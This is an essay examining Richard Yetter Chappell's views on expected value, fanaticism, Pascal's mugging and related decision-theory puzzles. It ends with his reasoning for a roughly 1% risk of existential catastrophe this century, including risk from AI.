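# Richard Yetter Chappell on expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

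## Expected value, fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Richard Yetter Chappell is a utilitarian philosopher at the University of Miami who writes the newsletter Good Thoughts. He wrote the textbook on utilitarianism.net with Darius Meissner and William MacAskill, according to the site's page *Our Purpose*. Utilitarians judge acts by how much good they do, counting everyone's good equally, and Chappell thinks a utilitarian should take the risk of human extinction seriously. One person's work against extinction usually has only a small chance of making the difference, and much of its appeal comes from multiplying that chance by enormous stakes. This invites suspicion because the con man in Pascal's mugging, a well-known thought experiment, uses the same reasoning to get his victim's wallet.

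### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of a £150 prize has an expected value of £1.50, so for someone who cares only about the money, it is a good buy at £1 and a bad one at £2. You can work out the probability in a raffle by counting tickets, but often there is nothing to count. The probability used is then a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.

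Expected value theory is the rule that one option is better than another if its expected value is higher. This seems like common sense for small everyday gambles, but the rule also applies to much stranger ones. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guest essay for utilitarianism.net that gives her views and not Chappell's, starts with two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, or ten lives in expectation, so B is better under the rule. But a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten lives in expectation, and so does a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27. The rule therefore ranks even this last gamble above Charity A, although choosing it means letting someone die for a chance that will almost certainly come to nothing.

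Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The two are connected because, if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today, and utilitarians give everyone's interests equal weight regardless of when they are born. Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction then has a high expected value. Whether the relevant chances are closer to Charity B's or to 10^-26 is a separate question.

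### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the con man his name in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, in which 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Even 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the mugger's number, is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three to the power of three and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.

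Yudkowsky agreed that the threat is absurdly improbable, but argued that this doesn't solve the problem. He had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor on which a hypothesis becomes exponentially less probable as the shortest computer program for it gets longer. A very short program can generate the mugger's unimaginably big number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory answer.

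Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal's wager, in which even a slim chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything one gives up on earth by believing in God. Yudkowsky thought the original wager was fairly easy to deal with, because so many possible gods offer infinite rewards for contrary behaviour. The mugger's offer is finite, so infinite rewards can't explain the problem it raises.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise, in a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to rely on argument. He offers to bring back double the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow, then ten times the contents. Pascal declines both offers and, when asked, puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly declines again, because he thinks the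 man is much less likely to be able to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

Then the mugger claims magical powers. Pascal has admitted that he maximises expected value, that he measures value in happy days, and that for him 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. His credence that the man has the powers is one in a quadrillion. His credence that the man has them and will also keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant, is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would therefore be an even trade, and the mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion:

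10^18 days × 10^-16 − 1 day = 99 days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal becomes vulnerable when he names a single credence for every promise the mugger might make. When the mugger offered money, Pascal lowered his credence as the offer rose. If he had kept doing this, with his credence falling at least as fast as the promised days multiplied, no promise would have been big enough to persuade him. Yudkowsky's point about short programs is a reason to doubt that a consistent reasoner can always do this.

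### Fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that any chance, however small, of a large enough payoff is better than a guaranteed good. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it formally as the claim that for any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

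You first fix the sure good and the odds, which can be as bad as you like, and then choose the prize. So fanaticism implies that some prize would make the long shot worth taking, not that any particular long shot is worth taking.

Expected value leads easily to fanaticism. A gamble with probability ε of a prize worth V has an expected value of ε × V, which is more than a sure thing worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If the sure thing is saving 1,000 lives and the odds are one in a billion, the gamble has the higher expected value for any prize above a trillion lives. This requires only that value can go that high, and on a utilitarian view it can, because saving a million lives is a million times as good as saving one, and there is no upper limit on the number of lives that count. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, accept that the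 best-supported versions of utilitarianism have this consequence for creating good lives.

Wilkinson's example is a choice about where to give $2,000. Spending it on bednets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The money could instead fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, with a tiny chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is only 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value, and the same would be true for a large enough finite number of lives. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

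Fanaticism is a separate problem from Pascal's mugging. You can refuse the mugger by disputing the probability, since your only evidence is the word of a man who has just tried to rob you. That reply doesn't work against fanaticism, where the probability is given, however tiny it is. Someone could therefore coherently refuse every mugger and still be a fanatic.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to show why it is hard to reject fanaticism. A person is dying, and there is no afterlife. God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. This seems like a good trade, so she accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², which is ten times the life for a chance only 0.1% lower. She accepts again. The offers continue, and after *n* swaps she holds a ticket for 10^*n*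 years that works with probability 0.999^*n*.

| Swaps made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | about 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Within an hour she has made 50,000 swaps with the devil, and she predictably dies that night. Kosonen points out that she could have stopped at ten billion years, with a better than 99% chance of getting them.

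Every swap multiplies her expected years of life by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected value would take them all. But the puzzle doesn't depend on expected value theory. It needs only two premises, that each ticket is better than the one before, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. If she stopped partway, she would be turning down a tenfold longer life to avoid a 0.1% drop in her chances, and Beckstead and Thomas note that no natural boundary separates high probabilities from low ones.

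### Recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects belongs to at least one of three kinds: reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is reckless if it implies that the last ticket, or something like it, is better than the first. Their definition of recklessness is nearly the same as that of fanaticism. A theory is timid if it implies that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight". A theory is non-transitive if it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

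The St Petersburg gamble illustrates a more serious problem with recklessness. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 happy lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every possible prize is finite. An expected value maximiser therefore prefers the gamble to any of its prizes, and would give back whatever she won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas construct a gamble of this sort for any reckless theory, using only transitivity and the principle that one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

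Kosonen describes how to take money from such a person. She starts with a slightly improved St Petersburg gamble, which adds one life to each prize. She knows that once she sees her prize, she will pay $100 to swap it for a fresh ordinary gamble. She prefers the improved gamble to an ordinary one, so she pays $50 in advance to block the swap. She could have kept the improved gamble for free by turning down every offer.

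Reckless agents also become obsessed with infinity. If a one in a trillion chance of some extremely long but finite life is better than a guaranteed century of life, then the same chance of an endless life is better too. This holds for any probability above zero, so only proof that the infinite reward is impossible could bring such an agent back to finite concerns. Recklessness therefore provides an argument for Pascal's original wager.

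People who find these implications intolerable usually turn to timidity, most naturally by putting a ceiling on value. But improvements near the ceiling hardly count. Suppose ten billion extra years of happy life take you almost to the ceiling, and compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives 10^10 happy years and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10^80 happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. With the ceiling, avoiding that extra second of misery can matter more than multiplying the happy years by 10^70.

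The other popular way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version fails because every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail, so the view would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by discounting only the extreme best and worst tails of a prospect. Their version still needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.00001, a bet with a 0.000011 chance of success can still be ranked above any certain payoff, which is hardly less objectionable than favouring the bets just below the cut-off.

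I find their objection from distant galaxies harder to shrug off than either of these.

The argument starts from a choice that looks trivial. One option creates some happy lives, and the other creates a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The second is plainly better. The next step adds a distant galaxy that we cannot affect, where the smaller number of lives will exist in exactly the circumstances in which the second option would pay off. Across the whole universe, the first option now gives the smaller number of lives with a slightly higher probability, and the second gives a vastly larger number with a slightly lower probability. Any timid theory must sometimes reject trades of this kind, so in some cases it implies that the plainly better option stops being better because of a galaxy we cannot affect.

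Beckstead and Thomas say that they aren't inclined towards non-transitivity, and they leave it to other work. It lets the dying woman agree that every swap is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first. But then she can no longer decide which ticket to hold by comparing them in pairs. If she also thinks the first ticket is better than the last, as most people would, she could pay a penny for each of the 50,000 swaps and another penny to get the first ticket back.

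### Where the debate stands

Some of the resistance to fanaticism may come from unreliable intuitions. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. People this insensitive to small probabilities are poor judges of gambles like the devil's. Beckstead and Thomas add that in real life anyone facing such an offer would rightly suspect trickery or hallucination, and that this suspicion may affect our reactions even to cases that rule it out. Both points weaken the intuition against fanaticism without giving us a reason to think fanaticism is true.

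One of the arguments for fanaticism combines stochastic dominance with separability. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Separability is the principle that uncertainty about distant places we can't affect is irrelevant to what we should do. Together they imply fanaticism, but Kosonen explains, following work by Jeffrey Sanford Russell, that they contradict each other when infinite gambles are included.

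Suppose Earth and a distant planet each play a St Petersburg gamble on the same coin, so that both receive the same prize. In a second arrangement, another coin decides which planet gets a single happy life, while the other planet gets one life fewer than twice the St Petersburg prize. Each planet, considered alone, now has the same odds as before, but every prize is one life smaller. By the two principles, the second arrangement must be worse. Yet the total number of lives is the same in both arrangements however the coins fall. One could keep separability only for finite gambles, which is all the argument for fanaticism needs, but one would then have to justify that restriction. Kosonen considers the debate inconclusive.

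Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position in between. He argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and excludes only the strongest forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. But we are all deeply uncertain about how much good and bad the universe contains apart from anything we do, and with enough of this background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value can stochastically dominate its rival. Tarsney concludes that even people who reject fanaticism must very often rank their options by expected value, and must sometimes give great weight to probabilities that seem small. When the probabilities are tiny enough and the stakes extreme enough, however, he thinks a rational person may either follow expected value or depart from it.

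## The mugger, the voter and the asteroid tracker

### Whose puzzles?

Critics often use the choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity as an argument against utilitarianism. In *Puzzles for Everyone* (2022), Chappell explains why he thinks this is a mistake. His example is the writer Erik Hoel, who described Beckstead and Thomas's paper as being about how badly utilitarianism handles small chances of huge payoffs. But their result applies to every theory, as they state in the first sentence of their abstract.

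Chappell argues that nobody can avoid the problem, because any complete moral theory needs an account of beneficence (our reasons to do good) and of how to act under uncertainty. A doctor who thinks it is always wrong to lie to patients still has to choose between a safe treatment and a riskier one that might do much more good, and her rule about lying won't help her. A theory that doesn't cover such choices may look better than utilitarianism, but only because it is incomplete. Chappell compares its defenders to skilled politicians who avoid taking a clear position.

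He doesn't claim that the utilitarian answer is comfortable. He rejects non-transitivity outright because he thinks it amounts to giving up on a coherent account of uncertain prospects. He also dislikes timidity, noting that risk-averse views may imply that we should destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a dystopia, even if an equally wonderful utopia is vastly more likely. He hopes we can avoid some reckless gambles too, but he is far from confident that we can.

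In *Puzzles for Some*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argues that these puzzles trouble only people drawn to very formal theories. The critic would decide how many of the devil's tickets to take by drawing balls from an urn, taking another ticket after each black ball and stopping at the first ball of any other colour. That way, the critic can avoid near-certain death. The critic can rank definite outcomes, such as ten years of life and a hundred, but has no general ranking of gambles, and thinks nobody has shown that a reasonable person needs one.

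Drawing from an urn is a strange way to decide. If nine balls in ten are black, the dying woman has a 1 in 10 chance of taking no tickets, and she would then lose a 99.9% chance of ten more years because of the colour of a ball. A commenter pointed out that she could decide in advance how many tickets to take, and the critic conceded that this was probably better. Stopping at any number is still timid, though.

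The first comment under the reply, evidently Chappell's, suggests that the critic has abandoned decision theory altogether. Decision theorists want a criterion for which gambles are worth taking, and a procedure that someone is happy to follow doesn't provide one. This seems right, but it makes "everyone" a slight exaggeration, because Beckstead and Thomas's proof is about theories and doesn't apply to a person without one. But such a person can't say that the utilitarian ranks the tickets wrongly, because that would require a ranking of her own.

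### One in a million

The devil can offer arbitrarily small probabilities, but the ones that worry real people are usually much larger. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, had heard people say that they must be falling for Pascal's wager because they put the risk they worked on at only 1 in 1,000. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), he argued that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place for probabilities of one in a million or higher, which he proposed as a conservative threshold.

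His evidence is that sensible people often act on such chances. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the risk of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than one in a million flights. Airlines still buy planes that can land on one engine, and pilots still rehearse for a failure they will probably never see. Nobody considers these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" asteroid at around 10^-6 to 10^-7 per century, and most people are glad that astronomers look out for them.

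We can't infer anything about smaller chances from the threshold. Lewis thinks that a chance of 10^-10 seems reasonably Pascalian, and that at 10^-60 we may need something other than ordinary expected value reasoning.

Lewis also saw that whether a risk meets a numerical threshold depends on how you divide it up. He roughly estimated that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. If you count each of ten steps separately, every step falls below one in a million. But someone who crossed like this every day for 80 years would have roughly a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury. Lewis therefore suggested that a risk should count if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

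### The voter and the asteroid tracker

In a comment on Lewis's post, Chappell agreed that a one-in-a-million chance is high enough to keep a gamble from being Pascalian, but he thought far smaller chances could be acceptable too if they are robustly grounded, meaning that evidence or a well-understood model supports them. He proposed that a probability is Pascalian if it is tiny, more or less made up, and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

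He argued for this by scaling up an election. Suppose, using our own numbers, that a win for the better party would benefit each citizen by £1,000, and that your chance of casting the deciding vote is one divided by the number of citizens. In a country of 10 million people, you have a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a £10 billion benefit, so your vote has an expected value of £1,000. With a billion citizens, your chance is 100 times smaller and the benefit 100 times larger, so the expected value is still £1,000, and the same is true with a trillion. Chappell sees no reason why voting should stop being worthwhile at any particular population size.

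A defender of thresholds could reply that votes come in large groups, and that perhaps we approve of voting in the trillion-person election because we are thinking of all the votes together. This is Lewis's point about slicing again.

The asteroid case is harder to explain away like this. Chappell imagines that astronomers have built robust statistical models from extensive observation, and estimate from them that a new tracking programme has a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction. He thinks we should clearly take the expected value calculation at face value and act on it. If we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, the programme would save 0.008 lives in expectation, so it would have to be very cheap. But if human survival would lead to 10^16 future lives, it would save 10,000 in expectation. Chappell is saying that people should trust this sort of calculation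 when they know where the probability came from, even though they distrust multiplying a minuscule probability by an enormous future.

Few real probabilities this small would pass his test. Another commenter on Lewis's post observed that very low estimates tend to hold up less well under further analysis, especially when little data supports them.

It also isn't obvious why a shaky probability should count for less. Suppose you think it equally likely that a project's chance of success is one in a million or one in a trillion. Your overall credence in success is then about one in two million, which is half the optimistic estimate, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of a million. Expected value theory doesn't penalise guesswork as such. Lewis told Chappell that he would rather build any scepticism into the probability itself, for instance by starting from a sceptical prior, and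 then take the result at face value. Chappell's answer to the mugger relies on this kind of argument.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

The argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who choose charities by rough calculation alone. One of his examples compares a restaurant that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars with another that has three reviews averaging 5. Most of us would trust the first rating more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. If you do the same for the restaurants, the first scores 4.70 and the second 3.97.

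The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what you believe before you look at the new evidence. Karnofsky applies the same idea to actions. He treats your prior about an action's value as a bell curve, and does the same with the likely error in somebody's estimate of that value. The adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate. Each is weighted by one over the square of its standard deviation (a measure of how spread out its curve is), so a rougher estimate changes your view less.

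Here is an example of our own. Experience tells you that the value of actions like this one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stranger claims that his proposal is worth 1,000,000, but the claim is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of 1,000,000 too. Your prior gets a weight of 1, and his claim gets a weight of 1/1,000,000², or 10^-12:

(1 × 0 + 10^-12 × 1,000,000) / (1 + 10^-12) ≈ 0.000001

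If he had claimed 10, with an error of 10, the answer would have been about 0.1. So by exaggerating, the stranger has made his offer worth less. In general, a claim of X with an error of X has an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1), which gets closer to zero as X grows. Karnofsky likes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, which should carry more weight than a threat to harm 3↑↑↑3.

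The adjustment also explains why Chappell might trust the astronomers. If the claim of 1,000,000 had an error of only 1, its adjusted value would have been 500,000.

### Does the answer work?

Chappell's version is looser. In his 2022 comment he wrote that Karnofsky's adjustment would plausibly require massive discounts on ungrounded estimates, roughly in proportion to the claimed impact. He offered this as a quick solution to Pascal's mugging, and added that his distinction between Pascalian and other gambles might be useful even if the solution failed. He was still inclined towards it in 2026, when he wrote in another forum comment that he treats astronomical stakes as implying "proportionately negligible probability". He added that the stakes of existential risk seem much more credible to him.

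A discount in proportion to the stakes is weaker than Karnofsky's. Suppose Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver *x* happy days is 1/(1,000,000*x*). Doubling the promise then halves the credence, so the expected gain is a millionth of a day however much the mugger promises. Since the wallet is worth a whole happy day to Pascal, he keeps it. But the expected gain never shrinks to zero, so he should still pay a mugger who asked for less than a hundred-thousandth of a livre. Proportional discounting protects him only if his initial credence is low enough.

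Everything depends on how fast credence falls. In this table, which uses our own numbers, the credence in a promise of *x* is 1/*x*², 1/*x* or 1/√*x*:

| How credence falls | Expected value of a promise of 1 million | Expected value of a promise of 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of the stakes | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 |
| In proportion to the stakes | 1 | 1 |
| With the square root of the stakes | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

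In the last row, the mugger wins by naming a bigger number. A prior that behaves like this has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls slowly. Karnofsky's bell curve has an extremely thin tail. With a standard deviation of 1, it gives an action worth more than 40 a probability below 1 in 10^300. That seems too low, because a few actions in history, such as stopping an epidemic, did enormously more good than a typical one. Yudkowsky's worry about short computer programs is also about fat tails.

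Under Karnofsky's formula, the mugger loses if our prior has thin tails, but we need some other reason to think it should have them. Karnofsky trusts his intuitions more than the formal framework. He also admits it is hard to justify any particular prior for charities, because it isn't clear what we should compare them with.

A more drastic response is to give some of the mugger's claims zero credence. In *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum writer defends assigning zero probability to any scenario in which we could influence infinite value. This lets us dismiss promises of infinite value, but it also means that no evidence could ever change our minds about them. The writer concedes that lowering our credence in large finite payoffs won't eliminate recklessness entirely.

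### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue, in which Pascal now lowers his credence as the promise grows. His credence that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (*x* + 1,000), so any promise is worth less than a millionth of a day of bliss to him. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly *x* days is 1/2^*x*, which makes the whole encounter worth almost nothing.

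Then the mugger's Boss turns up. She says that if the mugger was going to promise *x* days, 2^*x* others like him are silently promising the same. Each extra day halves the chance of the promise but doubles the number of muggers. These effects cancel, so every large promise adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total. The possible promises have no limit, so the total is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. Pascal objects that the chance of the story being true is one in 1,000 quadrillion. The mugger invites him to divide infinity by 1,000 quadrillion, which still gives infinity.

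Pascal can escape by making his credence fall exponentially, and Chappell could say something similar. If credence falls in proportion to the total offered by all the muggers, no offer is worth more than a small fixed amount. But Hiller and Hasan's mugger calls Pascal's new formula ad hoc, and he has a point. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the formula should be, except that he wants it to let him keep his wallet.

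A mysterious stranger then points out that the mugger has drawn Pascal's attention only to what he might gain by paying. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. This is no more absurd than the mugger's story, and Pascal has no reason to think it less likely. For every fantastic reward that might follow from paying, an equally likely one might follow from refusing, so Pascal can ignore both. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response, after the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager.

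Under this response, some small probabilities still matter. A car journey has a tiny chance of making climate change noticeably worse and a tiny chance of making things better, but harm is more likely, so the chances don't cancel. They don't cancel in Chappell's examples either, because a vote for the better party makes its victory more likely and tracking asteroids makes a collision easier to prevent. Hiller and Hasan can therefore accept both gambles while refusing the mugger.

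The weakness is that the cancellation has to be almost perfect. Suppose the promised reward is worth 10^30 days, and paying makes it more likely than refusing does by just 1 in 10^25. That difference is worth 100,000 days in expectation. The mugger has given his word, which the imaginary benefactors haven't, and this might be enough to make the reward slightly more likely if Pascal pays. Hiller and Hasan reply that a being with unlimited powers wouldn't need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger is lying. This is a good reason to doubt him, but it doesn't show that the two probabilities are equal to 25 decimal places.

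Their test and Chappell's can also give different results. Suppose a project would almost certainly do more good than harm if it had any effect, but its chance of having an effect could be anything from one in a billion to one in 10^20. Chappell would call this gamble Pascalian, because the probability is mostly guesswork. Hiller and Hasan would have no obvious reason to ignore it, because the possible harms don't cancel out the possible benefits.

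### Does Chappell accept fanaticism?

None of these answers covers the case where a tiny probability is genuine, and Chappell's writings support different conclusions about it. His treatment of the asteroid case comes close to fanaticism. He says that well-grounded probabilities aren't Pascalian however tiny they are, and that we should act on the expected value of a one in a trillion chance. If we apply this to every well-grounded probability and set no upper limit on value, we end up fanatical about those probabilities.

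Yet the story stipulates the odds of the devil's tickets, so they are as well grounded as odds can be, and Chappell still wouldn't take all the tickets. In the comment under *Puzzles for Some*, he writes that he would probably "take exactly N", although he finds it puzzling how to justify not going on to N + 1. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, he hopes to avoid at least some "double or nothing" gambles with humanity's existence by adjusting his theory of value. He suggests that some partiality might help in certain cases, together with diminishing marginal value for intrinsic goods, which means that each additional good adds a little less value than the one before.

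Diminishing value could give Chappell his N. Suppose, as our own illustration, that each tenfold increase in years of life adds the same amount of value. The expected value of the tickets then peaks at about 1,000 tickets, when the chance of survival is 37%, and falls with each further ticket. But this wouldn't make fanaticism false, because value would still have no upper limit, and the devil could tempt Chappell onwards by making the later prizes grow faster. Only a ceiling on value would rule that out, and a low enough ceiling would also make the asteroid programme a waste of money. Chappell doesn't say in any of these texts whether he would accept a ceiling, and they leave it unclear whether he thinks fanaticism is true in principle.

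## A 1% risk of existential catastrophe

Chappell can leave that question open because he doesn't think existential risk involves a tiny probability. In a 2023 blog post, he called himself an "x-risk agnostic" and said he leaned towards a risk of existential catastrophe of about 1% this century. He claimed no expertise and hadn't yet read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's well-known book on the subject. He was writing for others who think a catastrophe is unlikely but are very unsure how unlikely.

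Chappell starts with ordinary precautions against small risks. If he lived near a nuclear reactor, he would put the chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000, but he would still want it to have safety engineers. He would worry more about dying in a car accident, which is also unlikely but still makes seat belts worthwhile. He thinks the chance that we all die in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) may be about as high as his chance of dying in a car accident. He thinks society should spend something on investigating and reducing that risk unless we can confidently put it below something like one in a million.

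### Where the 1% comes from

Different ways of estimating existential risk give very different answers. Humanity has never wiped itself out, which suggests that the risk is low. But we see no sign of other civilisations in a very large galaxy, possibly because intelligent species tend to destroy themselves before they can spread. You could also defer to the experts on each danger, or assess the arguments yourself.

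Chappell doesn't know which approach to estimating the risk is best, so he divides his credence between them. Some approaches that seem reasonable to him give disturbingly high estimates. One is to consider the views of AI experts, many of whom are very worried. Another is to consider earlier hominids, which didn't do well once a more intelligent competitor appeared. Since he can't confidently rule these approaches out, he thinks he has to give them some weight.

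Here is an example with our own numbers. Suppose you have three models of the risk this century and give most of your credence to the most reassuring one:

| Model | Credence in the model | Risk according to the model | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Middling | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Gloomy | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The total is about 1.2%, which is 120 times the risk according to the model you find most credible. The gloomy model accounts for more than four-fifths of it. If someone convinced you to drop the gloomy model and you moved its 10% to the optimistic one, the total would fall only to about 0.2%. This is why Chappell says he can imagine an argument lowering his estimate from 1% to 0.1%, but can't easily imagine one showing there is nothing to worry about, since it would have to refute every worrying model at once.

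The result also depends on how you average the models' estimates. People who combine forecasts sometimes take a geometric average of the odds, which gives very high estimates less influence. With the same weights, that gives a risk of about 0.05%. But if exactly one of the three models is correct, and the credences are your probabilities of each being correct, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

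Chappell thinks any estimate of roughly 0.1% to 5% is reasonable. Estimates outside this range seem more extreme to him, but he admits that "these are all basically made-up numbers" and that he can't robustly defend them. He also allows that people who know more about the risks may reasonably hold much higher or lower estimates.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "I can't confidently rule this out" to "I must give it some real weight". Pascal couldn't rule out the mugger's story either, and if he had treated it as one more model and given it 1% of his credence, he would have handed over his wallet. In *Good Judgment with Numbers* (2024), Chappell himself says it would be insane to give non-trivial credence to every view we can't disprove, and cites Pascal's mugging as proof. So we can't use averaging to decide which models to include in the average. Chappell includes the pessimistic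 ones because he finds them credible. Someone who finds them as implausible as the mugger's story could use the same method and get a risk close to zero.

### The risk from AI

In forum comments on AI, Chappell stresses the difference between saying that something will happen and saying that there is a credible chance of it, by which he means more than 1%. He makes only the weaker claim. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is disproportionately likely to arrive in a decade when AI has recently made extraordinary progress that surprised almost everyone, and a fair number of experts think more of the same could soon produce superintelligence. He thinks it is much less likely to arrive before such signs appear, or centuries after them. If it hasn't arrived within a century of the first signs, he would think it more likely that nobody can build it at all.

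People could have made the same argument during earlier bursts of progress and been wrong. Ada Lovelace and Luigi Menabrea wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in the 1840s, and superintelligence did not soon follow. Chappell accepts the comparison. He thinks they probably should have considered rapid progress more likely in their own time than in an arbitrary decade, but still been about 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle.

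He suggests imagining a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He finds it incredible to deny that our period would be on it. If superintelligence arrives in one of those periods, and we have no idea which, each has a 1% or 2% chance of producing it. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe in our period would be 0.1% or 0.2%, at the bottom of Chappell's range. But this calculation ignores everything we know about today's AI systems, so it is more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate.

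Chappell's 1% covers every kind of existential catastrophe, but many people who have thought about AI for longer than he has give higher figures for AI alone. In early 2023, around the time of Chappell's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the risk from AI at 2%, MacAskill at 3%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10% to 20%, and Yudkowsky above 90%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going really badly. These estimates don't all cover the same outcome or period.

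Philosophers have also tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that resembles the "Swiss cheese" models used in accident prevention. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail: scientific barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on building it, AI goals that happen to leave us alone, and our ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. For the risk to be Chappell's 1%, each layer's chance of failing would have to be a little less than a third.

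That makes 1% look fairly optimistic, but the inputs are guesses too. Grossi argues that someone with no idea how reliable the layers are should estimate a higher risk than first appears, because of how the layers depend on one another. He also separates risk from uncertainty, a distinction that applies here because multiplying four guesses doesn't produce a measured risk.

### How much to spend

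Chappell rejects "fanatical" views on which 99.9% of the world's resources should go to reducing existential risk, but he also thinks that 0%, or even 0.001%, is imprudently low. Here "fanatical" describes a budget, not a view about gambles. His limits are easy to meet, since the world produces something like $110 trillion a year, so 0.001% is about $1 billion, while spending 99.9% would leave each of us with about $14 a year to live on.

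He rejects the larger figure because he thinks fanatics take too little account of uncertainty about both models and morality, and stake everything on one option. It isn't clear that he can use uncertainty in this way. He argues that we should worry about existential risk because even a modest credence in a high-stakes model makes the expected stakes high. If the stakes are astronomical, the same reasoning seems to let existential risk swamp everything else in the budget. Chappell (2024) more or less says so in *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)*, where he argues that you need a near-zero credence in prospects with enormous potential to stop them from swamping more ordinary ways of doing good.

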